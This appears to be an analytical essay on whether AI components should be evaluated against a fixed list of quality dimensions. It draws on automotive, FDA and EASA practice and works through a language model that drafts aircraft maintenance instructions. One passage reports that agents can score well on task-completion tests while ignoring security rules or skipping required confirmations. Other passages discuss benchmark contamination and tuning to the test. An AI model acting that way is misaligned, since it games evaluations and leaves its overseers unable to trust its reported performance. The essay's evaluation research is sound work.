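The need to compare components is a reason for common tests within each kind of use, since a hospital offered two sepsis models has to compare them, but nobody has to choose between a sepsis model and a pedestrian detector. Putting different kinds of component on one scale can hide important differences. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging every system it covers on the same eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. To make results comparable, it converts each test score into a band from 0 to 4, and any accuracy of 80% or more earns a 4, "excellent". A component that is wrong once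 in six answers gets the same band as one that is wrong once in 10,000. The thresholds are defaults that the researchers may revise, and evaluators must submit the original scores too, but a reader who looked only at the bands would miss the difference.

Their framework also leaves out robotics and real-time control because they think the tests for those fields are not yet mature enough. It therefore could not cover the car's emergency braking.

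Companies can use the same terms without having to follow the same list of duties. For example, a supplier and a carmaker who mean different things by "robust" need one definition, but they can adopt it without agreeing to test robustness in every product.

The third premise is the strongest, as the missing row for traceability in the Fujitsu table shows. It is a good reason to consult an official list, but not to rely on one alone, because official lists also have gaps. None of the six published lists would have prompted Uber's engineers to ask whether the system kept an object's past positions when its label changed.

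### The case against a fixed list

Critics of a fixed list point out that the relevant qualities depend on the use and the technology, so the same language model can need different tests in two jobs. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) identifies two critical issues for language models in cars, delay and whether the system's behaviour matches human values and intentions. But a mechanic who asks the same model for a repair procedure can wait ten seconds for the answer.

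Supporters can reply that a team may mark irrelevant dimensions "not applicable", as Raza and colleagues allow, but this works only if the mark means that the dimension doesn't matter. In their framework it can also mean that nobody could measure it. For example, their standard test of calibration needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, which some suppliers don't provide. Calibration is then marked "not applicable" unless the evaluators ask the model to state its confidence in words. The rule is meant to stop readers from taking a missing measurement for a failure, but a safety assessor also has to stop them from taking it for a pass.

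Dimensions also overlap. Raza and colleagues place resistance to attack under safety, whereas the AI Act covers deceptive inputs under cybersecurity. The overlap does little harm until a team adds up the scores. If the team judges accuracy, reliability and robustness all by the detector's miss rate, the total counts that rate three times. Raza and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the eight results separately. Anyone who wants a total must choose the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use.

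Many dimensions have no agreed metric or limit. *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (Heidrich, Kläs and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found 112 metrics for car software, very few of which came with limits. It adds that different tools calculate what looks like the same metric in different ways. A list can still include a dimension without a metric or limit if the team has to give a reasoned argument in place of a number. But arguments from two suppliers are harder to compare than numbers, so the list loses some of the comparability that made it attractive.

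The remaining worry is that people will work on the score and neglect the quality. Heidrich and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the car-parts maker Bosch, describe how carmakers commonly require suppliers of ordinary software to keep their code within set limits on a fixed list of complexity measures. One measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Code with a high count is usually harder to maintain. But engineers now often draw a model and use a tool to generate the code from it, and since nobody edits the generated code by hand, its complexity matters little. A supplier that simplified such code to meet the limit would spend money without making the car better.

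Experience with such lists has led some standards bodies to stop setting fixed metrics and limits. MISRA sets coding rules for the car industry, and its C++ guidelines recommend measuring code but leave the metrics and limits to each industry, organisation or project. Heidrich and colleagues say that general coding rules proved more useful across companies. Their position paper draws on experience and earlier studies and argues for their own goal-based method, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects would be. Still, it suggests that fixed limits become outdated sooner than fixed advice.

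Teams that choose a list for each project are still tempted to optimise for the score, since they can just as easily train a detector to suit a test they designed themselves. Test data that the developers never see protects better against this. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked whether qualified third parties could keep such data for devices that use generative AI. A standard list makes this easier to organise, because one laboratory can then serve many manufacturers.

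### A fixed minimum, or a reason for every omission

Some people who accept both sets of arguments propose a short mandatory list, plus additions that depend on the product. The AMLAS method works this way, with performance and robustness as its minimum.

The FDA is considering something similar. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes testing devices the way medicine tests doctors. According to Wilson Sonsini's summary, the tests would cover three baseline areas: safety (whether the device avoids dangerous behaviour), clinical proficiency (whether it can do its task) and generalisability (whether it can still do so across the conditions it will meet in practice). Devices that act on their own, for example by planning a series of steps and using other software, would face further tests.

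EASA requires a minimum analysis but sets no fixed scores. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposed third issue of the agency's concept paper, every applicant must characterise the AI system and assess its safety, security and ethics in full, while the depth of the remaining work depends on how much harm a failure could cause. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that the themes of its framework work best together and not "as separate checklists".

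Another compromise is to use a long list and require teams to justify everything they leave out. Information security has done this for years. An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification goes through a catalogue of 93 controls and gives a reason for each one it excludes. The carmaker's table of rejected dimensions did the same on a small scale. Raza and colleagues combine the two compromises. In their approach, evaluators consider all eight dimensions for every system, mark those that do not apply, and add tests for the particular use. For a personal-care assistant, an added test might check whether the assistant hands over to a human when the user is in distress.

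A team with no strong view about a dimension will tend to leave it out if it starts from a short minimum and adds to it, but keep it if it starts from a long list and cuts it down. The long list takes more work, and a tired team may write "not relevant" thirty times without thinking. It is probably still worth using for a general-purpose language model, whose ways of failing are poorly known. For a pedestrian detector, a short minimum and a good hazard analysis should be enough.

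### Testing the idea on a bought-in language model

Suppose an aircraft maintenance firm pays a supplier for access to a language model. For each job, the firm's own program finds the relevant pages of the maintenance manual and gives them to the model, which drafts instructions for a technician to follow. One hazard is that she tightens a bolt to the wrong torque and a part comes loose in flight. Real firms are already close to this. Bjerregaard reports in *MRO Industry Expands Potential AI Use Cases* that one generative AI project at the maintenance company AFI KLM E&M helps technicians find the right parts and documentation.

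The firm knows little about the training data and can't check whether they are representative or correctly labelled, so it can't assess most of the training-data qualities that mattered for the detector. The FDA faces the same difficulty. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that neither the agency nor a device's developer may know how a bought-in model works. One idea in the discussion paper is that the model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the agency. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents.

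No such file would help the maintenance firm directly, but the firm does control some of the data, because its program supplies the manual pages. The old qualities apply to those pages, which must be complete, from the current revision and for the right aircraft.

The model's outputs also vary between runs. Suppose that, for one job, it gives a wrong tightening value in 2% of its drafts. A single test run has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and 20 runs have a 67% chance. The firm would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The firm could avoid much of this by generating each instruction once, having an engineer check it and storing the approved text, so the variation no longer reaches the technician.

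More capable models may not solve the problem. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, cites work that found recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency between runs.

Variable output also makes it hard to define a pass. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA's paper for discussing risk and testing without explaining how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs differ each time. The maintenance firm may be able to let the wording vary, but require each draft to include every step in the right order, with every number, part name and warning matching the manual.

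Invented facts are the best-known weakness of language models. In *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (2025), researchers asked a leading commercial model how to treat the surface of titanium fasteners on the Boeing 787. It recommended a nickel plating 15 to 20 micrometres thick, which violated three aerospace standards. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites studies in which even models adapted to a technical field invented 15% to 25% of their answers to technical questions. Those rates are second-hand and may not hold for current models, or for a model given the right manual page, but they are a reason for the firm to measure its own rate.

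Suppose the firm issues 10,000 drafts a year and 1% contain a wrong value. A simple program that checks whether each number in a draft appears in the supplied pages might catch 90 of those 100 drafts. The other 10 could contain numbers that appear in the pages but belong to a different bolt. The program would also pass a draft that leaves out a warning, because it checks only the numbers in the draft.

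The technician is then the last protection, and her role also affects how a regulator would treat the tool. According to EASA, a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such checks, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Comparing every line of a draft with the manual counts as verification, but reading it and finding it plausible does not. Since the full comparison leaves the technician with little time saved, the firm can't easily claim both the time saving and the exemption.

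A component may also score well because the test questions were in its training data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports a re-analysis of a well-known programming benchmark in which some tasks gave away their solutions and others had weak tests. After correction, one system's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. Raza and colleagues would withdraw the result of any benchmark whose contamination measure reaches 0.40. The maintenance firm can't compare its questions with training data it has never seen. *CAMB* (2025) is a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, but any public benchmark may be in the training data of later models. The firm's own questions are safer if the contract forbids the supplier from training on what the firm sends.

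Contamination also creates a hazard that an ordinary benchmark would not reveal. If the model has memorised an old revision of the manual, it may give the old value even when given the new page. The firm can test for this by changing a value on a test copy of the page, say from 25 to 35 newton-metres, and checking whether the draft contains 35.

Finally, the supplier can change the model, and the maintenance firm may not even know. The detector's test results applied to version M52, and the carmaker decided when to replace that version. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists such updates by outside developers among the changes the FDA wants to control. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as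 ways to detect them. The firm could insist on a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement. It could also run 300 standard jobs every night, which at 95% confidence would reveal a failure rate of 1% or more, but not one of 1 in 1,000. After any change, the firm has to repeat the full test.

The table compares the eight-dimension framework with what the firm needs:

| Problem | Where Raza and colleagues place it | What the firm would test |
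|---|---|---|
| Unknown training data | Governance: documents about the model and its data | Whether the supplied manual pages are current and complete |
| Outputs vary between runs | Robustness: self-consistency, defined but not yet in use for language models | Repeated drafts of the same job |
| Invented facts | Safety: general factual questions | Every number, part, step and warning against the manual |
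| Test questions in the training data | Governance: contamination checks | Secret questions, and pages with altered values |
| Supplier changes the model | Governance: version and change records | Standard jobs every night, and a full test after each change |

Every problem has a place on the list, so the list would have been a useful reminder, but its names cover the maintenance assistant only because they are so broad. The tests in the last column come from the hazard of a wrongly maintained aircraft, and a team that ran only the framework's standard tests could miss a wrong tightening value. It could also leave out questions that the manual does not cover, such as one about a crack in a place that no procedure mentions. The model should then tell the technician to stop and ask an engineer. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests how language models handle such inputs in diagnostic conversations.

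Regulators seem to be moving towards judging the finished product. Covington reports that the FDA has made clear that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, and Wilson Sonsini concludes that benchmark results for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough on their own. According to the blog post, EASA's proposed third issue would allow ready-made language models only under strict limits on how critical their task is. None of this is settled, and the FDA's paper, which is open for comment until 19 October 2026, is not even draft guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the agency had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none of them generative, so manufacturers have no approved generative device to copy.

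### Whether a dimension predicts failures

A committee that wants to put a quality on a compulsory list should be able to show that it matters. For a quality such as robustness, the clearest evidence would be that components with worse scores fail more often in use than others with the same ordinary accuracy. If robustness scores don't help predict failures once accuracy is known, testing for robustness wastes effort.

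Most of the existing evidence is about general benchmark scores, and it is not encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites one study in which error-prone models scored about as well as more reliable ones. In another, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers. The second study does not show whether models with poor scores fail more often, which is what a committee needs to know.

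*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) offers one explanation for the gap. Many tests check only whether an agent finished its task, so an agent can score well while ignoring security rules or skipping a confirmation it should have asked for.

Researchers on ordinary software have tried to link metrics to faults. Heidrich and colleagues mention a study that found more faults in more complex block diagrams, which engineers use to design control software, but they call the study's evaluation weak. For AI components, no published study appears to have scored a set of products on the dimensions of a standard list and then followed those products in use. Raza and colleagues say their framework has not yet been validated in real deployments. The sepsis evaluations came close, but they covered only one kind of score for one product.

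A direct test is possible. Imagine 60 drafting assistants for the same kinds of maintenance job, from different firms and suppliers:

1. Before anyone uses them, a laboratory runs the same tests on all 60, covering accuracy and three or four other dimensions. It deposits the scores where nobody can change them.
2. The researchers define a failure in advance, for instance a draft that contains a wrong value or omits a step or warning.
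3. The assistants draft instructions for real jobs, but technicians keep working from the manual and never see the drafts. Two of the sepsis evaluations worked this way, and the practice has the name shadow deployment.
4. Engineers who do not know the scores check a random sample of drafts from each assistant. Waiting for complaints would not work, because some firms report more than others.
5. The researchers use 40 of the assistants to work out how well accuracy predicts the failure rate, and how much each further dimension improves the prediction. They then check the result on the other 20.

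The sample has to include assistants that failed their firm's own tests. If firms release only assistants that score well, the scores in the study will be nearly identical, and a dimension may seem useless just because every product already has enough of it. Shadow deployment lets the study include the failed assistants without endangering anybody.

The study would take a lot of engineers' time. Suppose assistants with good robustness scores fail in 1 draft in 1,000 and those with poor scores in 2 in 1,000. Engineers would have to check about 23,500 drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes a draft, that is nearly 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for five engineers. Drafts from one assistant share its weaknesses, so the study would need even more drafts than this.

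Testing a long list would make things worse. If researchers tested 30 useless dimensions one at a time, one or two would probably seem to matter by chance. With only 60 products, they would also struggle to separate the effects of 30 overlapping dimensions. Researchers can test only a handful of dimensions in a study of this size, and they should choose them before seeing any results.

A method that takes less work is to make one quality worse on purpose. The firm could give its assistant outdated manual pages for a tenth of the test jobs and see how much more often those drafts are wrong. This would show whether the quality can affect errors, but not how often real products lack it.

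Some dimensions need another measure of success. Traceability helps mostly after a failure, so it would look worthless in the main study. The researchers could tell each firm that one version of its model had a fault, and measure how long the firm takes to find every instruction that version produced.

Shadow deployment can't show whether technicians would have caught the errors. The FDA notes that, for some devices, it may be right to test the person and the AI together. Testing the drafting assistant this way would take a second experiment in a training hangar, with errors planted in the drafts and someone checking each job before the aircraft flies.

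If a dimension then failed to predict anything, the quality might not matter for this use, or the test might measure it badly. Running a second test of the same quality on the stored versions of the 60 assistants would help the committee decide which explanation is right, and the engineers would not have to check the drafts again.
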